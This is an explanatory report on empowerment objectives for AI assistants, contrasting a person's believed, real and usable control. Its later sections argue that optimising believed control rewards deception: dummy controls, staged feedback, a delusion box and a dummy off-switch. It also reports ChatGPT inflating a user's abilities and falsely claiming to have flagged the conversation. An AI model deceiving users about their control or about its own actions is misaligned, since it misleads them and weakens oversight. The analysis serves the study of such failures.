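# Perceived and actual control in human-empowerment objectives for AI assistants

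## Empowerment as a measure of control and as a goal for assistants

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent (a person, an animal or a robot) has over what happens next. More exactly, it is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions could carry into its future observations or into future states of the world. A prisoner with a key to the cell has more empowerment than one without, whatever either wants to do outside. Artificial life researchers introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for simulated creatures. Since the mid-2010s, others have proposed it as a goal for machines that help people. Such an assistant would act to increase a person's empowerment without first having to find out what that person wants.

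Whether that is a good goal depends on what earns a high score, and definitions of empowerment differ on this more than their shared name suggests.

### Control as communication

The mathematics of empowerment comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to analyse telegraph and telephone lines. The theory quantifies how much information gets through when a sender transmits a signal and the receiver gets a possibly garbled version of it. Empowerment measures control by treating the agent's action as the signal sent and the later outcome as the signal received. The action made a difference if an observer who sees only the outcome can work out which action the agent took, and it made none if the outcome gives her no clue.

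Mutual information puts a number on the clue. It is how many bits one variable, here the action X, tells an observer about another, here the outcome Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂( p(y|x) / p(y) )

In this formula, p(x) is how often the agent takes action x, p(y|x) is the probability that outcome y follows that action, and p(y) is the probability of y averaged across the actions. The sum runs over every pair of action and outcome. The fraction compares the outcome's probability after this action with its average probability. When the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and the pair adds nothing to the sum.

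Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

A device has two buttons and two lamps. When it works, the left button lights the green lamp and the right button lights the red one. If someone presses each button half the time, the green lamp lights on half of all presses but on every press of the left button, so the fraction is 1/0.5 = 2 and its logarithm is 1. The same holds for the red lamp. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, and no other probabilities of pressing the buttons give more, so the capacity is also 1 bit. When the device is broken, neither lamp lights whichever button the person presses, so the mutual information and the capacity are both zero.

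If a device fails a tenth of the time, the answer depends on what a failure looks like. If a failed press lights the wrong lamp, the sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.531 bits. If a failed press lights no lamp, it is 0.9 bits. Lighting the wrong lamp reduces the sum by nearly half a bit, rather than a tenth, because the observer cannot tell which presses failed.

The table below gives the mutual information per press for three habits of pressing, with the capacity in the last column.

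| Device | Each button half the time | Left nine times in ten | Always left | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 0.469 | 0 | 1 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong lamp on one press in ten | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.531 |
| No lamp on one press in ten | 0.9 | 0.422 | 0 | 0.9 |

### The 2005 definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied this to a simulated agent with actuators, the parts it acts with, and sensors. The signal sent is a sequence of n actions. The signal received is the reading of the agent's own sensor n time steps after the start. They defined n-step empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

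E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here aⁿ stands for a sequence of n actions. When each sequence has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits.

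Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. A box that the agent could not move blocked some paths and slightly lowered empowerment at nearby positions. A box that it could push raised empowerment, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could then control the box's position as well as its own. This gain appeared only when the agent's sensor registered the box. When the sensor reading left out the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits at every position, although the agent could push the box just as before.

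The original definition of empowerment covers both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work. They also point out that an agent that computes its empowerment from its own model of the world gets only an approximation, which a poor model will skew. This is the first appearance of the distinction between the effects an agent believes its actions have and their actual effects.

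### What an agent could do and what it does

The maximum in the formula is taken over all ways of choosing actions, including ones the agent would never adopt. Empowerment in this sense therefore measures what the agent could do in principle, which Klyubin and colleagues say generally differs from the change it actually makes. An agent that seeks high empowerment may stand at the edge of a cliff because jumping is one more option, yet never jump. The same holds when the agent is a human assisted by an AI. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the maximisation as a way to score a situation, not a model of what the human will do. The AI's actual behaviour does affect the score, because it is part of the channel and helps determine what follows from the human's action.

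Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and outcomes under the person's actual behaviour, without taking the maximum. In the table, the capacity column gives empowerment in the 2005 sense, and each column before it gives the effective empowerment of a person with that habit.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2005 quantity "potential empowerment" and illustrates how it differs from effective empowerment with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that maximises potential empowerment goes to the top, where every route down is open, and stays there. One that maximises effective empowerment goes down the hill, by a different route each time. Even specialists can easily confuse the two. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) explains effective empowerment with two agents locked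 in separate rooms, and says the one with a key has more of it even if it chooses not to leave. That description fits potential empowerment, because under the formula the paper goes on to use, an agent gains no effective empowerment from a key it never uses.

The effective version is more practical because it needs only samples of behaviour, not a search through every possible way of acting. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), for instance, estimates it for AI agents from the text of their interactions. However, the score also depends on habits. Someone who always wants the green lamp, always presses left and always gets it has an effective empowerment of zero, even though the device works perfectly. An assistant could raise her score to one bit by getting her to press at random, without changing the device.

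### From the agent itself to a human partner

For its first decade, empowerment was used mainly to motivate the agent that computed it. A robot driven by its own empowerment avoids dead ends and anything that would switch it off, because a robot that cannot act has zero empowerment. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) developed an earlier suggestion that a robot could also look after someone else's empowerment. The laws in the title are Isaac Asimov's fictional ones, under which a robot must not harm humans, must obey them and must protect itself. Words such as "harm" are hard to turn into a program, and people argue over their meaning in court, whereas empowerment is a channel capacity, which a machine can compute.

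The proposal defines three types of empowerment. Robot empowerment measures how much the robot's actions can influence what its own sensors detect, and serves as a proxy for self-preservation. Human empowerment measures how much the human's actions can influence what the human senses. The robot chooses its actions to keep this high, as a proxy for protecting the human from harm. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment measures how much the human's actions can influence what the robot's sensors detect. It keeps the robot where the human can influence it and rewards it for responding reliably to the human's actions.

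In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a human stands near a laser beam that she cannot cross. The beam does not harm the robot, which can block it with its body. Salge and Polani computed the human's empowerment for each place the robot might stand. It was highest where the robot blocked the beam, since she could then walk past. It was low where the robot stood right beside her and got in her way, and constant where the robot was too far away to affect her. The incentive to block the beam arises only when she is close enough to pass it. The robot had no programmed rule about lasers and needed no information about whether she wanted to cross.

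The robot did need a good deal of information about the human. The probabilities in the calculation come from the robot's forward model, its prediction of what follows from which action, and for most of the paper Salge and Polani assume that the robot already has an accurate one. They add the caveat that the robot must be able to pick out the human, know what she can do, and know how she perceives the world. The sensors the model gives her determine which of her abilities the robot will protect. If the model includes only a sense of her own position, the robot will preserve her freedom of movement and nothing else.

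Salge and Polani also list the time horizon as a critical limitation. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead will count any restriction on a person now as a loss, even if it gives them more freedom later. They compare such restrictions to environmental laws, which limit what people may do today to prevent lasting damage.

### Assistance without guessing goals

Designers usually build an assistant to infer what a person wants from her behaviour or feedback, and then help with that. The inference can fail because people act inconsistently, change their minds and do not always know their own goals. The right goal may also be missing from the list the assistant considers, in which case it will efficiently help with the wrong one. An assistant that simply increases the person's control seems to avoid these problems, which is the reason designers most often give for using empowerment.

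In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared goal inference with empowerment in a grid world, where a simulated human tried to reach a goal among blocks that only the assistant could move. When the human was boxed in at the centre, an assistant that inferred her goal from a short list containing it succeeded in all 100 trials. Success fell to 55% when the list lacked the true goal, and to 50% when every cell on the grid was a candidate. The assistant typically failed by putting a block on the real goal. The human then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant nothing further to learn from. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the human took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the goal-inference assistant had the short list containing her goal. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is the better method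 when the set of goals is small and correct.

They then tested real people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with three thrusters. Computing the true channel capacity was too slow for live play, so they simulated ten random sequences of actions from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions instead. The assistant, or copilot, received this variance as a small bonus on top of its reward for landing. Twenty participants each played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without (p < 0.0001).

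Participants' sense of control moved in the same direction, but less clearly. Their average agreement that they had sufficient control over the lander was 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, a difference that was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. Their comments suggest that the copilot kept the craft stable but made it somewhat harder to steer sideways. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered instead of landing, which kept every landing site available.

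In both experiments, the empowerment term is what Du and colleagues call the agent's estimation of the human's empowerment. On the grid, the assistant assumes that the human can step into any free neighbouring cell. In Lunar Lander, it computes the estimate by running the game's simulator forward. Neither estimate takes into account what the human believes her actions do.

Random simulation works badly in larger environments, so *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses effective empowerment instead. Its objective is the mutual information between the human's current action and the state of the world at a random later moment, summed over time with later terms discounted. The assistant learns to estimate this from experience by training two predictors of future states, one that takes the human's action into account and one that ignores it.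 Its reward is the difference between the two, which is higher when the human's action helps to predict the future, a sign that the action affected what happened.

On the block-moving task with two blocks, the new method and the 2020 method performed about equally well. With more blocks, the 2020 method did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In its cramped layout, the new method scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant, 39 for one that inferred rewards and 5 for the 2020 method. All the humans in these experiments were simulated.

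Myers and colleagues also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees the human a minimum average reward if she chooses better actions more often than worse ones, her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and every state is reachable. The result depends heavily on the assumption of evenly spread goals, but real goals cluster. In their own counterexample, a couple decides to have a child and so gives up many possible holidays. An assistant that maximises options would have a reason to obstruct that decision. Partly to address this sort of problem, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its measure on the goals a person could reach instead of on channel capacity.

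The assistant learns the probabilities in this calculation from what actually followed the human's actions, without an explicit model of the world. The formulation also assumes that the human and the assistant see the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations might game the reward.

The choice of whom to empower also matters. Yang and colleagues trained assistants in grid worlds to raise one user's effective empowerment and measured the effect on a bystander. Compared with a reference assistant without this objective, these assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions.

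### Empower, a method for language models

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Its method, Empower, cuts finished programs at random points and uses a language model to estimate how probable the text after each cut is. It then takes the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that stretch and stop.

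An inequality links empowerment to predictability. The mutual information between the programmer's next piece of text and the later program can never exceed the entropy (unpredictability) of that text. If her next words are easy to predict, writing them gives her little influence over the program, so the assistant may as well write them. The assistant should leave hard-to-predict text to her, since she presumably has a decision to make there. The inequality supports completing predictable text better than it supports leaving the rest to her, because an unpredictable word need not be important. The name of a variable can be as hard to guess as the choice of an algorithm.

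In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same underlying model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words). Asked which they would enjoy using more, 78% chose the Empower assistant (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, a 31% higher rate (p = 0.0002), and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. While 61% found its suggestions more relevant, a split of that size could easily occur by chance among 18 people.

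This is decent evidence that programmers like an assistant that finishes the obvious part and then stops, but it is weaker evidence about empowerment. Empower made fewer suggestions than the baseline (about 208 per person against 333), and they were shorter (44 characters against 82), so programmers may have preferred it partly or entirely because its interruptions were fewer and shorter. Liking, acceptance and deletion also don't measure how much control the programmer had over her program.

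*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* calculates empowerment from a language model's predictions of what a coder would type. The formula includes neither the programmer's understanding of her code nor how the code behaves when it runs. A lay summary of the paper describes the training text as what the assistant "is confident every human would write", but the programs used for training were solutions written by another language model, Google's Gemma 3.

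The definition of the channel's output has changed over these two decades. In 2005 it was the reading of the agent's own sensor. In the laser simulation it was the human's senses as the robot modelled them, in the work of Du and of Myers it was the state of the world, and in Empower it is the text of the program. An outcome the person never notices would not have counted under the first definition but can count fully under the later ones. None of the assistance methods computes empowerment from what the person believes their actions do. *Active Inference* (2026) separates that belief-based measure from "objective empowerment", the capacity computed from the actions' true effects.

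## Believed control, real control and usable control

The formula for empowerment needs a table of probabilities, which gives the chance of each outcome after each action. The table can describe what a person's actions really do or what she thinks they do, and *Active Inference* gives the two results different names. Write p(outcome|action) for the real probabilities and q(outcome|action) for the ones she believes. Objective empowerment is the capacity of the real channel, and subjective empowerment is the capacity of the believed channel:

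Objective empowerment = max I(action; outcome), computed with p(outcome|action)

Subjective empowerment = max I(action; outcome), computed with q(outcome|action)

Objective empowerment is the control she could have in principle, and subjective empowerment is the control she believes she could have.

Believed and real control can differ in everyday software use. Someone who lets an AI coding agent work on her files relies on some boundary when she decides whether the agent may continue without asking again. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) points out that this boundary may be a rule the model reads on every turn, a sandbox (a closed-off area of the computer) that may or may not cover a particular folder, or just a habit she has picked up from watching the agent. She may feel equally sure of all three, even though some protect her files better than others.

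### Two meanings of "perceived"

In the early empowerment literature, an agent "perceives" its influence if its sensors register the effect. This differs from subjective empowerment, for which "perceived control" would otherwise be a natural name. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as "the perceived amount of influence or control" an agent has. In their formula, the outcome is the agent's sensor reading, and the probabilities are the real ones. The agent doesn't need to have any beliefs, so a designer can compute its empowerment from outside without the agent knowing anything about it.

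The box-pushing simulation from the same paper helps separate the two meanings. A sensor that registered the pushable box raised the agent's five-step empowerment from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, or from 61 distinguishable results to about 221. Salge and colleagues explain that the better sensor lets the agent tell apart more of the world states it can produce, but doesn't let it produce any new ones.

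Suppose the agent senses the box but is convinced that it is too heavy to move. Its empowerment in the 2005 sense still reaches 7.79 bits, because the box moves and the sensor registers the movement. Its subjective empowerment is at most 5.93 bits, the highest value Klyubin and colleagues found on the grid when the box was immovable. Conversely, an agent with no sensor for the box may know that it is pushing one.

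Later work sometimes combines these meanings. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021), a review of trust between people and robots, describes empowerment as a measure of the control an agent "has and perceives". It also discusses a feeling of control, which arises when the sensations that follow a movement match the brain's prediction. This feeling depends on an action the person has taken, so it differs from subjective empowerment, which also covers actions she has never tried.

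The survey by Salge and colleagues comes closer to the modern distinction by noting that an agent can only approximate its own empowerment from its model of the world. If the model represents what the agent believes, that approximation is the agent's subjective empowerment.

A measure of a human user's control depends as much on which outcome we choose as on which probabilities we use. If a user has a switch that reliably turns a pump on and off in another building, she has one bit of control over the pump, but none over anything she can see or hear. In the examples below, an outcome is what happens in the world, whether or not she notices it.

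### The four-button panel

A panel has four buttons, labelled light, fan, heater and blind. A person must press exactly one of them, once. A working button operates one device, and a dead button does nothing. Each button has one certain result, both in reality and in her beliefs, so each capacity is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. (She has to press something because leaving the panel alone would be a fifth option, which would complicate the arithmetic.)

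In case A, all four buttons are dead, but she believes they all work. She expects four different results, so her believed capacity is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In reality, nothing happens whichever button she presses, so there is only one possible result and her real capacity is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

In case B, all four buttons work, but she believes only the light button does. She expects one of two results, the light or nothing, so her believed capacity is 1 bit, while her real capacity is 2 bits.

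In case C, all four buttons work, but the wires run to the wrong devices. The light button starts the fan, the fan button starts the heater, the heater button moves the blind, and the blind button turns on the light. She trusts the labels, so she expects four results. There are four, so both capacities are 2 bits.

In case D, every button does what its label says and she knows it. Both capacities are again 2 bits.

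| Case | Believed capacity (bits) | Real capacity (bits) | Buttons she is wrong about | Devices she can operate on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all dead, believed to work | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B: all work, three believed dead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C: all work, wired to the wrong labels | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| D: all work as labelled | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In case C the two capacities are equal, although she is wrong about every button. Capacity depends on how well the results distinguish the buttons, not on which button produces which result, so swapping the wires doesn't change it. *Active Inference* notes that subjective empowerment gets closer to objective empowerment as beliefs become more accurate. But the two can also be equal when the beliefs are entirely false, so an assistant that compared only the two capacities could not distinguish case C from case D.

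The same problem arises with real interfaces. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a keyboard with randomly reassigned keys. Each key still types exactly one character, so as much information passes from keypress to text as before, but the layout is much harder to use.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a more general result about how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from the outcome. In their smallest example, the person has one of two goals. The interface delivers the one she pursues nine times out of ten, and otherwise fails without giving any clue to her goal. The outcome then carries 0.9 bits of information about her goal. If the interface swaps the two goals' outcomes, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but she never gets what she was pursuing. They show that no measure that stays the same when the goals swap labels can guarantee her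 any chance of success.

Their proof assumes that the person keeps acting as before, but a real person would often learn. If she could press the buttons in case C repeatedly, she would know the wiring after three presses at most, and could then operate all four devices at will. Practice would not help in case A. Real capacity is therefore a reasonable guide to what she could learn to control, but a poor guide to what she controls now. The difference matters most for controls that people rarely practise using, such as an emergency stop.

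### Being wrong and not knowing

In the panel example she is certain of everything she believes, but people are often unsure. Suppose all four buttons work but the labels have worn off, and she thinks each button is equally likely to operate any of the four devices. Every entry in her table of beliefs is then 1/4. Since she expects the same mixture of results from every button, her subjective empowerment is 0 bits, the same as if she were certain that none of the buttons worked.

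Now suppose that the labels are clear, but she thinks there is an even chance that the power is off, so she expects each button to operate its own device half the time and otherwise do nothing. Her subjective empowerment is half of 2 bits, or 1 bit, the same as in case B. An assistant could not tell from her subjective empowerment whether she was mistaken or merely unsure.

The simulation in *Active Inference* shows how knowledge can raise empowerment. An agent stands in a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm, chosen at random, and a shock at the end of the other. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Before its first move, left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action in the formula. The cue counts as a second, which gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. After visiting the cue, the agent expects a different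 observation from each of its three actions, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If it goes straight into an arm instead, it has to stay there, and its empowerment falls to zero.

In this simulation the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, so objective and subjective empowerment are equal. However, an observer who could see the cheese would calculate the agent's empowerment as 1.585 bits from the start, because each action would then have its own certain result. The agent gains information from the cue but no new routes. "The real effects of an action" therefore has no complete definition until someone specifies which facts about the situation to hold fixed.

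According to Salge and colleagues, when an agent's information about its situation is correct but incomplete, empowerment computed with less information about the state of the world is, on average, never higher than empowerment computed with more. They call empowerment computed from such incomplete information "subjective". The 2026 definition also allows false beliefs, and then the rule fails. In case A, the believed capacity is 2 bits higher than the real one. For the panel, objective empowerment means the capacity given the actual wiring, whether or not anyone knows the wiring.

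### Usable control

Neither capacity describes what the person can do in case B or case C. *Active Inference* calls the missing quantity "true empowerment", meaning what an agent can actually do, as opposed to what its environment allows or what it believes is possible. According to the paper, a definition would have to account for false beliefs and for how goals and preferences narrow an agent's choices. The paper does not provide a working definition and uses subjective empowerment in its simulation instead.

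A more descriptive name for this third notion is usable control, meaning what a person can bring about in the real world when she acts on the knowledge she has. It takes her false beliefs into account, but it is less clear that her preferences should reduce it. In the paper's example, a footballer with the ball at her feet has a lot of potential control over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, her wish to score leaves only one option, so her "actual" empowerment is smaller. By the same reasoning, a cheese-loving agent in the maze always has zero actual empowerment, because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese.

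This repeats the weakness of effective empowerment, since someone who reliably gets what she wants scores zero. The footballer knows how to shoot wide and could still do so if she changed her mind. Usable control should include options that a person understands but does not want, and exclude those she would take but does not know about.

The last column of the table applies this idea to the panel. In case B she can turn on the light on purpose, but she could start the fan only by accident, by pressing a button she thinks is dead. In case C every press operates a device, but never the one she meant. The entries in this column are counts of devices, not capacities in bits. Turning them into a score requires further assumptions, such as what she does when she wants a result she thinks is impossible.

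Whichever score is used, believed control can exceed real control, but usable control cannot, because she can only get outcomes that a real button produces.

Players of a video game noticed something like this difference. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had 12 people play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Du and colleagues later used. Without help, they rated the statement "My actions were carried out" 4.83 out of 7 on average, but "My intended actions were carried out" only 2.75. With an assistant that corrected for their mistaken expectations, the averages were 5.50 and 5.25, and only the rise in the second was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The group was small, and the ratings record impressions, not measured control, but they suggest that people can distinguish a control that responds from one that does what they intend.

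*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on AI chat assistants, also makes knowledge part of empowerment. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate or her actions do not fit her values. An assistant that led her to mistake a forest with endangered species for degraded scrubland would disempower her, even if it took away none of her options. Disempowerment in this sense is broader than a loss of usable control, because it includes false beliefs unrelated to the effects of her actions.

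### What an assistant can compute

The calculations so far assume that someone knows both p and q. Researchers can read both from a small simulation they built, but in large environments, as *Active Inference* notes, they usually cannot get the true probabilities. A deployed assistant has only estimates. It computes "objective" empowerment from its own model of the world and "subjective" empowerment from its model of what the person believes. If it wrongly thinks that the dead panel in case A works, it will credit her with 2 bits of objective empowerment.

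Existing proposals all depend on estimates of this kind. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the robot has a model of how the world works and another of how people would pursue each possible goal. The model of people can include what they know about the robot's actions and what they expect of one another, so it can represent mistaken beliefs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that their own guarantees apply to the modelled human, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

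An inaccurate estimate can make an assistant less helpful. In their grid world, Du and colleagues also tried the simpler variance measure they used for Lunar Lander. With the human trapped in a corner, the success rate fell only from 100% to 99%, but the average number of steps to the goal rose from 5.24 to 8.79. The assistant failed when the less accurate measure led it to block the goal.

Beliefs are harder to estimate than physical effects because nobody can observe them. Reddy and colleagues (2018) inferred them from behaviour. Their method assumes that a player chooses nearly the best actions given what she thinks the controls do, and searches for the beliefs under which her actions make sense. People played Lunar Lander as though the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant used the estimated beliefs to work out where a player was trying to go, then fired the thrusters that would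 actually take her there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less, which suggests that the estimates at least partly matched their expectations.

But the same actions can fit many beliefs. With data from a single task, the method may infer that the player expects every action to lead straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues reduce the problem by observing several tasks and, optionally, by assuming that she expects only results that some available action could produce. That assumption holds in case C, where she expects each button to do what another button does, but it rules out case A, because no button on a dead panel produces any of the results she expects. An assistant that relied on it would estimate her believed capacity as zero and miss the illusion.

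A player might understand the physics but rely on a simplified picture of the game because she can't plan quickly enough, so the estimates may not reflect her beliefs. The method also requires her goals to be known during training, since Reddy and colleagues found that estimating beliefs without known goals was usually too difficult. Measuring subjective empowerment from behaviour therefore requires the goal inference that empowerment was meant to avoid, unless the person first practises on tasks whose goals the assistant already knows.

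### The off-switch example

The panel example has a single press and no assistant. A second example has two periods and an assistant that the person can switch off. In each period when the assistant is on, she can do nothing, ask for one of six tasks, or switch the assistant off. Each of these eight actions has a different result, so the period offers log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

If she switches the assistant off in the first period, it stays off in the second. She then has only two actions with different results, such as doing nothing or doing one simple task by hand, so the second period offers 1 bit instead of 3.

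The switch works whether or not she knows about it. If she knows, she uses it in the first period with probability 1/4; otherwise, she never uses it. The capacity of a single period depends on her options, so this probability does not affect it, but it does determine how often she enters the second period with the assistant off. The assistant cannot disable the switch, but it can choose whether to tell her about it.

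## Why a target of believed control rewards illusions

An assistant can raise a person's subjective empowerment by giving her more real control and telling her about it. It can also leave her real control as it is and change only what she believes. The argument that it will often settle for changing her beliefs runs as follows:

1. The score depends only on what the person believes her actions do.
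2. The assistant can change those beliefs.
3. Changing beliefs is often cheaper than changing the world.
4. So an assistant that optimises the score strongly will often choose the illusion.

The first premise holds for any assistant whose target is subjective empowerment, because the only probabilities in its formula are the believed ones. None of the assistance methods described so far uses this target, but a developer could come close by training an assistant on users' ratings of how much control they feel they have.

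Subjective empowerment is less risky in *Active Inference*, where an agent computes its own subjective empowerment. That agent acts partly to make its beliefs accurate, so its believed control rises when it learns something true. An assistant trying to raise someone else's believed control has no such reason to keep that person's beliefs accurate, and the measure doesn't supply one. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent can fully satisfy the empowerment measure while knowing little about its environment. Curiosity-based measures would push the same agent to learn more.

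### Any panel can reach the maximum

Suppose a person has n actions and can imagine at least n different outcomes. An outcome cannot reveal more about her action than there is to know, so her believed capacity is at most log₂ n bits. The assistant reaches that limit by convincing her that each action has its own certain outcome. If q is the table of probabilities she believes and C(q) is its capacity, then

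max over q of C(q) = log₂ n

whatever the real probabilities p may be. Telling her the truth sets q equal to p and earns C(p), which cannot exceed log₂ n either. A false belief can therefore always match the score of the truth, and it can beat the truth whenever the real results of her actions overlap.

On the four-button panel, the limit is 2 bits. If every button works as labelled (case D), an accurate belief already reaches it. If they all work but she thinks three are dead (case B), the assistant can raise the score from 1 bit to 2 by correcting her. The target favours deception only when an accurate belief would score below the limit.

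Suppose all four buttons are dead and she knows it, so the score starts at 0. If the assistant repairs one button and tells her, she believes she can choose between the light and nothing, which is worth 1 bit. Two repairs earn 1.585 bits. Three earn the full 2, because the dead button doing nothing counts as a fourth distinct result. A repair she never hears about earns nothing, but the assistant can also get 2 bits by repairing no buttons and persuading her that the panel now works.

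It doesn't have to persuade her completely. If she is 80% sure that the power is back on, and otherwise expects nothing to happen, her believed capacity is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits, slightly more than two real repairs would yield.

### How to create the belief

The simplest way to increase believed control is to exaggerate what a person's options achieve. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. When the chatbot told him he was making mathematical discoveries, Brooks was sceptical because he had not finished high school. According to Michigan Public (2026), it then told him that his new mathematics could break encryption. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the exchange lasted more than 300 hours and that Brooks came to believe the fate of the world depended on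 what he did next.

The case is evidence that an assistant can greatly inflate a person's view of what she can do. It is not evidence that an empowerment target would cause this, because OpenAI did not train ChatGPT to maximise anyone's empowerment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, attributed the problem partly to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user.

A dummy control looks as if it works but has no effect. Luo (2004) reported in *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button* that New York had deactivated most of its pedestrian buttons long before, when computers took over the traffic signals, but had left up the signs with instructions to push them. CBS News gives a similar account of the "door close" buttons in American lifts. For software, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, cite a Facebook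 setting that supposedly limited data sharing to "Friends Only" but still gave access to the apps those friends used.

A chatbot can create a dummy control with words alone. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been reinforcing his delusions, it told him that it was escalating the conversation for review at OpenAI and had submitted "multiple critical flags". Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the transcript and found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT could now do this. OpenAI confirmed that it could not.

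Staged feedback makes an action appear to have an effect. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) warns that AI systems could learn to time the events they cause to match people's actions, which would give people a false sense of control. The timing alone doesn't make that sense of control false. If an assistant turns on a light every time a person presses a disconnected button, and only then, the person really does control the light through the assistant. The control is an illusion if the light would have come on anyway. For example, an assistant that knows a timer will switch on the light at six could suggest, a few seconds before, that the person press the button. An assistant could also display "heater on" while the heater stays cold.

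The extreme case is control of everything the person sees and hears. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes this for an agent that deceives itself. Its "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs the program on the real observation and gives the agent the result. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

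Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. An agent that maximises reward would program it to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. If the agent expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box no later than when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds. An agent whose goal is a certain observation would have the box display that observation if this is quicker than reaching the goal without the box. An agent that tries to predict its inputs would use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because the box's output contains no information about the outside world. Ring and Orseau present these arguments formally, but *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that they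 are not complete proofs.

An assistant whose target is a person's believed control would put the box around her instead of itself. She presses a dead button, sees the light come on and has no reason to doubt her control. The assistant still sees the real world, which helps it keep the deception going. A measure of real control would also be high inside the box if it used what the person senses as the outcome, as the 2005 definition does, because her actions would determine what she sees.

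In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar case, an "experience machine" that would give people the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. Nozick argued that we would refuse to plug in, partly because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. This objection is even stronger for control, because having control means affecting what happens. People also choose whether to enter Nozick's machine, while the assistant's user might never know that their control was an illusion.

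*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes basing an agent's utility on its model of the environment instead of its raw observations. The agent then gains nothing from observations it knows to be fake, but it needs an accurate model. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. For an assistant, the equivalent change would be to compute the person's control from the assistant's model of the world instead of the person's own, which would make real control the target.

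### Scoring a dummy off switch

In the off-switch example, a dummy switch scores higher on believed control than a working one, even though the person may discover that it is a dummy. Suppose the assistant decides whether to give her a working switch, a dummy or none. This report's own calculation adds her believed capacity in the two periods, weighting each possible second period by its probability.

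| What she has | First period | Second period | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dummy switch she believes in | 3 | ¾ × 3 + ¼ × log₂ 7 = 2.95 | 5.95 |
| No switch | log₂ 7 = 2.81 | log₂ 7 = 2.81 | 5.61 |
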